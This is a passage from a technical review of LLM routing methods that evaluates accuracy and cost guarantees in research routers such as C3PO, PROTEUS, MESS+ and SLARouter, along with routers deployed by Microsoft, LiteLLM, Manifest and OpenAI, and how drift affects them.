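*C3PO* (Valkanas, Pal and colleagues, 2025) guarantees cost instead of accuracy. The operator sets a budget per query and a small allowed chance, α, of exceeding it. For each combination of thresholds, C3PO calculates the cost of each of N sample queries and sorts the costs from lowest to highest. It accepts the combination only if the cost at position (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, is within the budget. With 99 queries and an α of 5%, that is the 95th lowest cost. It then picks the accepted combination whose answers agree most often with those of the most expensive model, so it needs no graded answers.

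The proof covers thresholds fixed before anyone looks at the cost sample, but C3PO checks many combinations on the same sample and keeps one that passes, so the selection problem arises again. In practice it did little harm, since costs exceeded the limit in only one of 300 runs. C3PO's guarantee on accuracy is much weaker. With three models, ten levels for each threshold and 150 queries, Valkanas and colleagues prove with 95% confidence that C3PO's rate of disagreement with the most expensive model is at most 32 percentage points higher than that of the best thresholds. This limits accuracy loss only indirectly, because the most expensive model can also be wrong.

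All of these guarantees, including those of Learn then Test, assume that new queries come from the same mix as the sample. The low failure rates in the table depend on this assumption too, because Hu and colleagues split each task family at random. In the earlier example of a cascade tuned on support questions, a guarantee calculated from those questions would not have covered the legal ones. Hu and colleagues say their audit does not cover changes in traffic, model updates or changes in what an operator promises.

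### Averages that hide a failing group

A router can keep its average accuracy on new queries and still do badly on one group of them, as in Elbakoury and colleagues' example of the cheap model that fails every question about interactions between medicines. They argue that such groups are common in practice because a router's mistakes tend to fall on particular groups. If a router learned mostly from English queries, it is more likely to misjudge the difficulty of queries in less common languages. Those queries are also rare, so errors on them barely change the average.

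The suggested separate minimum for each group keeps good answers in one group from hiding bad ones in another. The minimums must average at least the overall target, weighted by traffic, or the operator has to keep the overall target as well. Within a group, good answers can still hide a smaller group of bad ones. A minimum also doesn't force the router to use the strong model for medical questions, since a cheaper model could meet it. An operator who wants the strong model there should add a rule requiring it.

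Stating the target as a share of the strong model's score can also hide a large increase in errors. If the strong model is right 99% of the time, a target of 95% of its score allows accuracy to fall to 94.05%, which raises the error rate from 1% to 5.95%.

Pareto Testing can handle several limits at once. In one experiment, Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues limited the average loss of accuracy and also capped the loss on the worst class of question at 15 points. When they allowed a larger average loss, the cap on the worst class became the limit that restricted the choice of settings.

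Certifying a router's accuracy on a small group of queries takes many graded answers. If medical questions are 1% of traffic, a random sample of 2,000 queries contains about 20 of them. Even if the router gets all 20 right, a router with 90% accuracy would also get them all right 12% of the time, so a test that allows a 10% chance of wrongly certifying a router can't certify 90% accuracy for the group. An operator would have to add more medical questions to the sample and grade them.

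## Experiments with routers that accept an accuracy target

An audit identifies the setting to deploy for one accuracy target, and the operator has to repeat it when the target changes. Four newer routers, OmniRouter, PROTEUS, MESS+ and SLARouter, take the accuracy target, α, as an input. All four penalize inaccuracy. The penalty rises while accuracy is below α, which moves queries to better models, and falls while accuracy is above α. OmniRouter estimates accuracy from its own predictions, PROTEUS from graded answers during training, and MESS+ and SLARouter from users' ratings while the router runs.

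### OmniRouter and predicted accuracy

*OmniRouter* (Mei, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines the operator's problem as minimising total cost while keeping average accuracy at or above α and limiting how many queries each model handles at once. The router chooses models for a group of queries together. In the tests, it routed a group once a second, while one to four new queries arrived every tenth of a second.

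A predictor first estimates each model's accuracy and cost on each query by combining a trained network with the results of the 16 most similar past queries. Ignoring the limits on how busy each model can be, the router then gives each query to the model with the lowest

cost − w × predicted accuracy,

where w is the price of accuracy. This is the usual learned-router score with its sign reversed, except that the operator doesn't choose the weight. The software starts from some w, calculates the average predicted accuracy of the whole group, raises w if the average is below α, lowers it if the average is above, and repeats.

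Suppose α is 85% and a group has four queries. The cheap model costs 1 per query and the expensive one costs 10.

| Query | Cheap model's predicted accuracy | Expensive model's predicted accuracy | Query moves to the expensive model when w passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 97% | 450 |
| B | 85% | 93% | 112.5 |
| C | 70% | 90% | 45 |
| D | 50% | 80% | 30 |

With every query on the cheap model, the predicted average is 75%. Moving D raises it to 82.5%, and moving C as well raises it to 87.5%. No value of w gives 85% here, although Mei and colleagues state that the average equals the target whenever w is above zero. Their statement holds exactly only if a query can be split between models, but the mismatch is small for large groups.

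A more serious limit is that the equality applies to predicted accuracy. If the predictor overrates the chosen models by 5 points, actual accuracy will be 80% when the router calculates 85%, and nothing in the routing process corrects the error. Such errors are likely, because a router that picks models by predicted accuracy tends to pick the ones it has overrated. OmniRouter's predictions of whether a model would answer correctly were right 81.3% of the time.

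On about 2,700 exam and maths questions with ten models, OmniRouter reached 75.19% accuracy with a target of 75%, at a cost of $0.0515, while CARROT reached 72.41% for $0.0680. OmniRouter closely matched its target, but this result covers only one target. When Mei and colleagues raised the target from 70% to 90%, OmniRouter's cost rose by only 48%, while the cost of EmbedLLM, a router that ignores cost, reached more than four times OmniRouter's. They present this as evidence of control. However, an oracle reaches only 90% on these questions, so no real router could be expected to meet the highest target. OmniRouter spent $0.054 at that target, barely more than at 75%, and almost certainly missed it, so its low spending is poor evidence of control.

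### How PROTEUS turns a target into a choice

PROTEUS takes the target as an input alongside each query, so one trained router can serve customers with different targets. Bhatti and colleagues describe the routing in four steps:

1. A small encoder with 22 million parameters turns the query into an embedding.
2. One part of the network predicts each model's chance of answering correctly, p_i, without using the target.
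3. Another part reads the embedding and the target and outputs a quality preference, μ, between 0 and 1. A high μ favours quality. (CARROT's μ runs the other way.)
4. The router picks the model with the highest score, where

score_i = p_i + μ × b_i − (1 − μ)^γ × c_i.

Here c_i is the model's cost, and b_i is a learned bonus, the same for every query, for models that are generally strong. The exponent γ, which PROTEUS learns within a range of 2 to 8, controls how quickly cost stops mattering as μ rises.

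For example, take γ = 3 and costs on a scale from 0 to 1. A small model has a predicted accuracy of 0.80, no bonus and a cost of 0.05, and a large one has a predicted accuracy of 0.88, a bonus of 0.10 and a cost of 0.60. At μ = 0.2, the small model scores 0.774 and the large one 0.593, so the router picks the small model. At μ = 0.6, the scores are 0.797 and 0.902, so it picks the large one. The router switches models at about μ = 0.4.

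To teach the network which μ suits which target, Bhatti and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the router tries choices and learns from a reward. Each training session fixes one target for several batches of queries, then draws another. The penalty for missing the target, λ, changes as training goes on:

new λ = λ + 0.4 × (α − accuracy on recent queries), or 0 if that is negative.

Suppose λ is 1.0, the target is 90% and the router has just got 84% right. Then λ rises to 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 1.024. If the router next gets 95% right, λ falls by 0.4 × 0.05 to 1.004. The reward for a choice is

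w_q × correctness − w_c × cost + λ × (correctness − α),

so a higher λ makes correct answers worth more. The network also receives λ as an input during training and learns to raise μ when λ is high, which tends to happen with demanding targets.

After training, PROTEUS holds λ at 1.0 and responds only to the query and the target, so the deployed router never compares its accuracy with the target. Calibration happens during training, on graded answers from every model in the pool. The operator no longer has to tune a setting for each new target, but a large change in prices requires retraining, which takes about four hours on one GPU.

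The penalty may also matter less than its place in the design suggests. The weights w_q and w_c are fixed functions of the target. From the lowest target to the highest, w_q rises from 1 to 7.4 and w_c falls from 7.4 to 1, so the reward would favour accuracy at high targets even without λ. Removing the constraint mechanism lowered accuracy by 0.27 points on RouterBench and 0.53 on SPROUT. Bhatti and colleagues call the mechanism essential, but they don't report how many targets the router met without it.

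### Does PROTEUS meet its targets?

On held-out queries, PROTEUS met every fixed target. The targets ran from 85% to 91% on RouterBench and from 85% to 95% on SPROUT.

| Benchmark | Targets | Average accuracy | Cost per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 85–87% | 88.8% | $0.20 |
| RouterBench | 87–89% | 90.4% | $0.29 |
| RouterBench | 89–91% | 91.3% | $0.50 |
| SPROUT | 85–88% | 92.3% | $0.30 |
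| SPROUT | 88–92% | 93.8% | $0.62 |
| SPROUT | 92–95% | 96.0% | $1.69 |

The compliance rates in the paper, such as 11%, 22%, 44% and 67%, are all multiples of one ninth, which suggests that each benchmark had nine targets. If so, the perfect record means that all nine targets were met on one set of queries. Unlike Learn then Test, the method has no proven guarantee for new queries.

PROTEUS treats the target as a floor and often exceeds it by a wide margin, up to 6.3 points on SPROUT. Accuracy was within 2 points of the target for 44% of targets on RouterBench and 11% on SPROUT. Bhatti and colleagues describe the excess as a deliberate buffer against changes in the queries. But the operator can't set the size of the buffer, and it may be expensive. On SPROUT, raising accuracy from 92.3% to 93.8% doubled the cost. An operator who needs only 85% would probably prefer to give up some accuracy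 for a lower cost, but the results don't show whether PROTEUS can do this. The paper's example of an economy customer, who expects 75%, is outside the range of targets tested.

The paper also reports a correlation of 0.97 to 0.98 between the target and the quality preference μ. This shows that the router raises μ when the target rises, but not that it meets any of the targets.

The comparisons with other routers are weaker than they look. Bhatti and colleagues' version of OmniRouter met 22% of the targets on RouterBench and none on SPROUT, but it routes one query at a time, while the original balances a group of queries. The paper also lists this version's average accuracy on RouterBench as 66.2% and doesn't explain how it could then meet any target of 85% or more. The paper tests CARROT at three fixed cost weights and does not tune it to each target. On SPROUT, CARROT's most quality-focused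 setting scored 89.9%, enough for any target up to 89%, and the model o3-mini scored 90.7% alone. PROTEUS's advantage at those targets is its lower cost, which was $0.30 per thousand queries at the lowest targets, compared with $2.24 for CARROT at that setting and $5.50 for o3-mini.

PROTEUS did less well when the target changed during a run. In four scenarios of 1,000 queries each, the target jumped, drifted upwards, rose and fell in a cycle, or followed a pattern of busy and quiet hours. PROTEUS was at or above the target 77% of the time on RouterBench and 82% to 86% of the time on SPROUT. Some of the failures on RouterBench were unavoidable. In the drift scenario, the target climbed steadily from 80% to 95%, so for the last quarter of the run it was above the 91.4% that an oracle reaches. SPROUT's oracle reaches 98.6%, so unreachable targets don't explain the failures there.

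Chance probably explains some of the misses, because accuracy varies a lot over a short stretch of queries. A router that is right 94% of the time in the long run will miss a 90% target in about 8% of stretches of 50 queries. A contract with an hourly accuracy target is therefore harder for the same router to meet than one with a monthly target.

### The conflict with the plateau

Averaged over its targets, PROTEUS reached 90.1% on RouterBench and 94.0% on SPROUT, well above the best of Lu and colleagues' 21 routers.

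| Benchmark | Study | Nearest neighbours | Best router | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | Bhatti and colleagues | 77.2% | 90.1% | 91.4% |
| RouterBench | Lu and colleagues | 80.4% | 80.4% | 91.7% |
| SPROUT | Bhatti and colleagues | 73.8% | 94.0% | 98.6% |
| SPROUT | Lu and colleagues | 86.8% | 86.9% | 98.0% |

The SPROUT results are hard to compare across the two studies. In the PROTEUS tests, o3-mini alone beat the best of Lu and colleagues' routers, and nearest neighbours did 13 points worse than in Lu and colleagues' tests. The studies evidently differ in their queries, grades or tuning.

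The conflict is sharper on RouterBench, because the two studies report similar results for everything except PROTEUS. Their oracle scores differ by 0.3 points, and in both studies nearest neighbours does about as well as the best single model. PROTEUS closes 90% of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the oracle (12.2 of 13.5 points). The best routers that Shihab and colleagues tested closed at most 14% of the gap, on other benchmarks.

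The target mechanism can't account for this, since PROTEUS still reached about 89.8% on RouterBench without the constraint. The remaining possible explanations are the accuracy predictor and the scoring formula. The predictor, a small encoder with a single output layer that gives one probability per model, resembles the classifiers that got no further than the plateau Lu and colleagues found. Bhatti and colleagues say that the nearest-neighbour router and a similar one "default to expensive models" instead of learning which queries need them. This fits what Lu and colleagues saw in their routers, but it doesn't explain how PROTEUS avoids defaulting to expensive models.

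Running PROTEUS and a tuned nearest-neighbour router on the same split of RouterBench, with the same grades, would settle the matter. Without that test, 80% is the safer expectation for those eleven models, because it comes from many methods tested under one set-up and roughly matches what the PROTEUS paper found for nearest neighbours.

### MESS+ and a running debt

A router can also keep adjusting after deployment if users report whether its answers were good. *MESS+* (Woisetschläger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a router designed for service-level agreements, which are contracts that promise a minimum quality. Its target is the share of requests that satisfy the user.

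MESS+ keeps a running debt, Q, which starts at zero. After each answer,

new Q = Q + α − s, or 0 if that is negative,

where s is 1 if the user was satisfied and 0 if not. With a target of 75%, each bad answer adds 0.75 to the debt and each good one removes 0.25. For the next request, the router picks the model with the lowest

V × cost − Q × predicted satisfaction,

where V is a constant that the operator sets. This is an ordinary learned router with a cost weight of V/Q, so the weight changes after every answer. When Q is zero, only cost matters and the router picks the cheapest model.

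Suppose V × cost is 0.02 for a cheap model and 0.20 for an expensive one, and their predicted chances of satisfying the user are 70% and 90%. The router uses the expensive model when Q × 0.20 exceeds 0.18, that is, when Q is above 0.9. Two bad answers in a row raise the debt Q from 0 to 1.5, so the router switches to the expensive model. Three good answers then reduce Q to 0.75, and the router returns to the cheap model.

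Woisetschläger and colleagues prove that the expected shortfall in average satisfaction over T requests is at most a constant divided by T, plus 1/√T. The second term alone allows a shortfall of 3.2 points after 1,000 requests and 1 point after 10,000. A larger V saves money but increases the constant, so the router takes longer to reach the target. They suggest setting α slightly above the promised level to allow for the shortfall. The proof assumes that, after enough requests, the models the router rates most highly satisfy users more often than the target requires, so the guarantee doesn't apply if no model in the pool is good enough.

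The guarantee depends on a lot of feedback. The router needs a rating for every answer to update the debt. To train its predictor, it also sends some requests to every model and needs a rating for each answer. In the experiments, it did this for about one request in ten at the start, falling to one in a hundred by the ten-thousandth request. Woisetschläger and colleagues acknowledge that asking people to rate several answers to the same request could be confusing. Their experiments used the benchmarks' right-or-wrong grades instead of user ratings.

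With three Llama models on eight benchmarks, MESS+ met the target on all eight and used about half as much energy as either RouteLLM or RouterDC, another router. But the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, used on its own, met the target on seven of the eight and used less energy than MESS+ each time. Averaged over all eight benchmarks, that model satisfied 68.2% of requests using 0.54 megajoules, compared with 68.4% and 1.08 megajoules for MESS+.

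### SLARouter and missing ratings

SLARouter is designed to work with few user ratings. Woisetschläger, Mammadli and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Optimal LLM Routing with Limited User Feedback under User Satisfaction Guarantees*, note that fewer than 5% of requests may get any feedback, and then only on the one answer the user saw. SLARouter explores by sending a request to one randomly chosen model and learns only from the rating of that model's answer. It keeps the same running debt as MESS+, but uses its own prediction of satisfaction when a rating is missing.

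That substitution weakens the guarantee. Let φ be the share of requests with ratings. Over time, the shortfall shrinks towards (1 − φ) times a bound on the predictor's error, rather than towards zero. For example, if 20% of requests get ratings and the predictor overestimates accuracy by 5 points, the router can settle 0.8 × 5 = 4 points below the target while the debt stays under control. Rating a larger share of requests or improving the predictor would reduce this gap, but more traffic would not.

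The proof also assumes that ratings arrive at random. Woisetschläger and colleagues note that in practice people mostly give feedback when they are unhappy. The ratings would then understate the quality of the service, so the debt would grow and the router would spend more than necessary. The paper leaves this problem, and ratings that arrive in bursts, to future work.

They tested SLARouter with four Qwen 3.5 models on 11 benchmarks, with ratings on 20% of requests. Average satisfaction met the target on all 11, compared with 5 of 11 for MESS+. The margins were thin, however. On GPQA, satisfaction averaged 45.0% against a target of 45%, with a spread of 1.6 points, so some runs almost certainly missed. As with MESS+, a single model was often cheaper:

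| Benchmark | Target | SLARouter's satisfaction | SLARouter's energy (MJ) | Cheapest single model that meets the target | Its energy (MJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPBench (agent tasks) | 65% | 65.1% | 2.71 | 35B, 66.2% | 2.94 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45% | 45.0% | 0.06 | 122B, 49.7% | 0.11 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 83% | 83.1% | 1.65 | 9B, 86.4% | 0.92 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 75% | 77.7% | 0.97 | 9B, 75.9% | 0.55 |
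| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 85% | 85.6% | 0.32 | 9B, 88.5% | 0.11 |

A single model met the target with less energy than SLARouter on nine of the 11 benchmarks. SLARouter used less energy only on ACPBench and GPQA, the two where the lowest-energy model that met the target was large relative to the task. Each benchmark contains one kind of question, which gives a router little variety to exploit, so a mixture of tasks might favour routing more. The results show that an operator with uniform traffic should grade a sample of answers from each model before adopting a router.

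CARROT used 1.25 times as much energy as SLARouter on average, but CARROT's figure includes the energy used to train its predictor. On LAMBADA, a reading test, CARROT's total was 0.50 megajoules. The mix of models it chose would use about 0.09 megajoules at the single-model rates, less than SLARouter's 0.17. The predictor is trained only once, so SLARouter's advantage could disappear with more traffic.

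When ratings are scarce, a language model can act as a judge. GPT-5.4 agreed with the benchmark's own grades 94.4% of the time on ACPBench and 87.9% on GPQA. Violations of the target dropped sharply once the router had ratings from only about 90 interactions on ACPBench and 35 on GPQA. The judge's mistakes would affect the debt in the same way as a predictor's.

### What supports the word "non-monotonic"

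Bhatti and colleagues' results for CARROT fit their claim that a setting's effect depends on the dataset, but the results don't show a non-monotonic effect. Accuracy falls with each increase in the cost weight on both RouterBench and SPROUT, going from 89.9% to 83.9% to 74.0% on SPROUT. Three settings are too few to rule out a small reversal between them.

The paper cites RouterBench and RouterEval for non-monotonicity but describes no particular result from either. RouterEval looks like a weak source for the claim because, according to Mei and colleagues' comparison of routing datasets, it records answer quality but not token usage. Its data alone therefore can't show how accuracy changes as a router spends more. RouterBench does record costs, but the sudden loss of accuracy that Lu and colleagues found when they tested IRT-Router on it was not non-monotonic.

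The SLARouter experiments give better evidence that a larger model can be less accurate. On GSM8K, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 87.9% of questions correctly and the 122-billion-parameter one 84.2%, while the larger model used more than three times as much energy. The pattern was the same on BoolQ, where the smaller model scored 88.9% and the larger one 87.1%. A setting that moves more queries to the largest model would raise costs and lower accuracy on both datasets. OmniRouter's cost even fell slightly when the accuracy target rose above 85%.

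## What is known from routers in use

Few operators publish how routing affects accuracy on live traffic, and much of the public evidence comes from companies that sell routers. Even Kotte tested the cascade on recorded queries from a working product, not on live traffic.

The most reliable of the remaining sources is *Switchcraft*, by Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues at Microsoft. It describes its method in full and reports tests on more than 12,000 queries, all run offline. LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* is much smaller and tests LiteLLM's own routers, though it reports a poor result for one of them. OpenAI is a good source on how it changed ChatGPT's router, but it gives no accuracy figures. *Everyone is building LLM routers, we deprecated ours* (Perez, 2026) draws on four months of real use at Manifest, a company that connects applications to language models, but it gives a vendor's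 opinion without measurements.

### Switchcraft and tool calls

Switchcraft is a learned router for agents, programs in which a language model carries out tasks by calling tools, such as a function that places a share order. It uses DistilBERT, the small model that FrugalGPT used as a scorer, to predict from the request how likely each of eight models is to make the correct tool call. The router picks the cheapest model whose predicted chance is above 50%, or the model with the highest chance if none passes.

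| System | Accuracy | Cost per million queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.3% | $6,420 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 82.3% | $4,310 |
| GPT-5-mini | 77.3% | $860 |
| Switchcraft, best of 20 training runs | 82.9% | $680 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 72.4% | $210 |
| GPT-5-nano | 79.2% | $190 |

The router cost 84% less than GPT-5.3-chat, the best single model. The router's small lead in accuracy is doubtful, because the 20 runs averaged 81.9%. Agarwal and colleagues picked the best run using the validation queries, on which GPT-5.3-chat beat the router by 83.6% to 82.9%.

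The more expensive models weren't always better. GPT-5.4 cost about 50% more than GPT-5.3-chat and made more mistakes. GPT-5-mini cost more than four times as much as GPT-5-nano and did worse.

List prices also predicted actual costs poorly. Kimi-K2.5 wrote such long answers that it cost 31% more than it would have at the average length. Qwen-3.5-9B has the same input price as GPT-5-nano and less than half its output price, but it cost slightly more per query. Its answers were longer but still cost less than GPT-5-nano's. The extra cost came from the input, mainly because Qwen splits the same text into more tokens.

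Agarwal and colleagues also varied the router's setting and averaged the results over all 20 runs. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 increased accuracy from 81.9% to 82.8% and cost from $730 to $1,080 per million queries. They also tried a rule that picks the cheapest model whose predicted chance is within a distance δ of the highest. As they reduced δ from 0.2 to 0.001 in three steps, accuracy rose each time, from 82.8% to 85.2%, and cost rose from $840 to $4,170. Neither the threshold nor δ matched the resulting accuracy, so both control it only indirectly. Average accuracy never fell as the threshold rose or δ shrank, but averaging could hide dips in a single router.

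At δ = 0.1, the average run reached 83.5% accuracy and cost 73% less than GPT-5.3-chat. This is better evidence for routing than the headline result because it doesn't depend on picking the best run.

The test checks each tool call against a reference answer without running the tool, and it grades a conversation one turn at a time. It therefore can't show how often an agent would finish a whole task.

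### LiteLLM's random control

A router that saves money and loses little quality may do no better than a random mix of the same models. LiteLLM tested for this with a shuffled control, which kept the number of prompts one of its routers had sent to each model but assigned the prompts at random. Cost and the mix of models therefore stayed about the same, so any difference in quality had to come from how the router matched prompts to models.

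The test used three Gemini models and 300 prompts, made up of 120 chat messages, 90 coding tasks and 90 maths and exam questions with answers that a program could check. A model from another provider compared each answer with the flagship's, the flagship being the most expensive of the three. The win rate counts a tie as half a win, so the flagship scores 50% against itself.

| Strategy | Cost | Win rate against the flagship | Checkable questions correct, out of 90 |
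|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship for everything | $9.32 | 50.0% | 82 |
| Semantic router, threshold 0.3 | $4.89 | 48.2% | 82 |
| Semantic router, threshold 0.2 | $3.89 | 46.8% | 82 |
| Cheapest model for everything | $0.25 | 43.7% | 81 |
| Complexity router, tuned | $3.89 | 41.5% | 71 |
| Shuffled control | $3.78 | 39.2% | 68 |

The complexity router scores a prompt by rules, such as whether it contains code. It beat the control by 2.3 points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.2 to 4.8, so its choices may have been no better than random. It also did worse than the cheapest model alone and cost about 16 times as much. On the training prompts, its score had an AUROC of 0.524 for predicting when the cheap model would fall short.

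Much of the damage came from the middle model, which received most of the complexity router's prompts. It cost 14 times as much as the cheapest model but answered only 63 of the 90 checkable questions correctly, while the cheapest answered 81. It also generated more hidden reasoning, which the operator pays for, than the flagship did.

LiteLLM's semantic router compares a prompt with labelled examples and sends it to the flagship when no example is close enough. At a threshold of 0.2 it beat the control by 7.7 points, and LiteLLM concludes that its choices added value. But the control copies the complexity router's mix of models, including its heavy use of the poor middle model. The semantic router sent 38% of prompts to the flagship, and its cost suggests that nearly all the rest went to the cheapest model. A random mix in those proportions would score

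0.38 × 50 + 0.62 × 43.7 = 46.1%,

against the router's 46.8%. At a threshold of 0.3, the same calculation gives 47.0% against 48.2%. The router's choices may therefore have been worth only about one point, too little to distinguish from chance with 300 prompts. The judge was also noisy, and reversed its verdict on 32% of pairs when LiteLLM swapped the order of the answers.

### Why Manifest withdrew its router

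Manifest launched a router in March 2026 that sorted requests into four levels of complexity. It deprecated the router in June and scheduled its shutdown for 1 September. Perez reports "mixed results" among 7,000 users and gives several reasons for the decision.

A prompt often doesn't reveal how hard the task is. A request to improve a software project's tests could be trivial for a personal website and extremely difficult for the Linux kernel, and the router has to choose a model before any model has looked at the project. LiteLLM's results for its complexity router are consistent with this. A router that can switch models partway through a task would be less affected.

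Perez also argues that caching saves more than routing. When a conversation stays with one model, the provider can reuse the text it has already processed and charge 75% to 90% less for it. Switching models loses this discount. If the new model's list price is a fifth of the old one's and the discount is 90%, reading the conversation so far costs twice as much after the switch. But this argument depends on the price gap. If input prices differ 80-fold, the cheaper model costs less even without the discount.

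The other reasons are that switching models makes an agent behave inconsistently, and that the unpredictability makes the system harder to test and maintain. Perez gives no measurements for either. Manifest still sells other tools for managing model requests.

### OpenAI's router in ChatGPT

OpenAI introduced a router in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the *GPT-5 system card*, the router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on measured correctness, which answers users preferred, and when users switched models. Preferences and switches are imperfect signs of accuracy, since a user may, for example, switch because a correct answer was too brief.

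*GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reports that users complained about worse performance and a loss of control after the launch. OpenAI said it had fixed faulty routing and brought back an older model, GPT-4o. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* reports that the company also let users choose a mode.

The router changed which models people used. In a post quoted by Willison (2025), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the share of users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. These figures count users, not queries, and don't show whether the answers improved.

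In September 2025, OpenAI began testing a second kind of routing, which switched sensitive and emotional messages to models designed to handle them with more care. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the switch applied to individual messages (quoted in Willison, 2025). Such a change alters the mix of models for reasons unrelated to cost or average accuracy.

Three months later, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning models for free users and subscribers to its $5 Go plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, citing WIRED, reports that these users would by default get GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the decision to cost.

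Automatic choice remained in use elsewhere. OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) show that since June, Plus and Pro users have been able to decide whether the fast mode may switch to a slower one. In August, OpenAI announced a button that lets free users ask for more reasoning. In November, Sood's *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter* (2026) reported that ChatGPT Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, choose a model for each task.

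### What shifts a setting after launch

Accuracy can change at a fixed threshold, for example when users start sending different requests. On Switchcraft's validation queries, 15% of requests that offered the model one tool ended in a wrong call, compared with 40% of those that offered 11 to 50 tools. If customers connected more tools to their agents, accuracy would probably fall at the same threshold.

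A router can also fail on a type of query that its training data barely covers. Agarwal and colleagues compared two versions of their router on the same tool-calling queries, using an earlier pool of eight OpenAI models. The version trained on agents' requests reached 82.7% accuracy, and the second version, trained mostly on chat and exam questions, reached 77.5%. GPT-5-nano alone scored 78.8% at less than a quarter of the second version's cost.

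Models change too, sometimes without changing their names. GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model on 5 May 2026, and OpenAI updated it on 28 May and 24 June. The 28 May update, which was meant to reduce overly long answers, also applied to developers using OpenAI's API. A threshold that an operator had tuned to the original version would then apply to a model with different behaviour and costs.

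A cascade's threshold doesn't depend on prices, so when prices change the cascade keeps making the same choices, even if they are no longer the cheapest way to reach the target. With a cost weight, a price change immediately alters the models' scores and can change which model is chosen. At a weight of 0.01, the earlier question about tax on an inherited house went to the medium model, which scored 0.83 against the large model's 0.74. If the large model's price fell from $20 to $10 per thousand queries, its score would rise to 0.84 and the router would choose it instead. The operator would then spend $10 per thousand such queries instead of $3, without changing the setting.

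Operators see a rise in cost on the next bill, but they can miss a fall in accuracy because nobody grades most answers. Conformal guarantees don't cover changes in the queries. LiteLLM's documentation warns that a router can match the operator's own labels for easy and hard prompts and still pick models that answer badly.

LiteLLM can run several router configurations on the same sample of live requests without changing what users see. Microsoft (2026) provides code for customers to evaluate its Foundry router, which chooses among 28 models. With either tool, the operator still has to supply a reliable way to grade the answers.

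### A simulation of drift

Researchers call these changes over time "drift." Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, simulated 4,800 requests to four kinds of model under limits on computing and response time. The mix of tasks and the quality of some models changed after requests 1,600 and 3,200.

They correct for this by running every model on a random sample of requests as an audit, and re-estimating quality and cost from recent audits. The router uses a cautiously low estimate of quality and a high estimate of cost, so a newly updated model gets little traffic until there is good evidence that it performs well.

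| Router | Share of the ideal router's total quality |
|---|---|
| Trained once on the first 400 requests | 96.9% |
| Retrained every 200 requests on audits from the last 700 | 97.6% |
| Retrained every 200 requests on all past audits | 97.6% |

The ideal router uses each model's true average quality and cost at every moment. The frozen router lost quality relative to this ideal, and retraining recovered about a quarter of the loss. Discarding old data made no measurable difference to the total, although Lee and Wong found that the router that kept all its data adapted more slowly after the second change.

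How much data to keep is a trade-off. Leaving out constants and logarithms, Lee and Wong's limit on the prediction error is

√(s / (ρW)) + the total change over the last W requests,

where s is the number of features of a request that affect the outcome, ρ is the share of requests audited and W is the number of recent requests used. A longer window reduces random error but includes more outdated results. With 28% of requests audited, as in the simulation, a window of 700 requests holds about 196 audits. At an audit rate of 1%, the same number of audits would take 19,600 requests, and the models or the queries could change several times in that period.

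Auditing 28% of requests by running the other three models on them would also take roughly as much computing as answering all the users' requests, based on the simulation's typical computing figures. Lee and Wong leave this out of the router's budget.

They say the simulation doesn't show how large the gains would be for real language models. Its changes were abrupt and its audits were unbiased, while real drift may be gradual and graders can share the same errors. To test this properly, they propose collecting prompts over several months or product releases, running every model on the audited prompts, and replaying the requests in their original order with audit rates from 1% to 30%.
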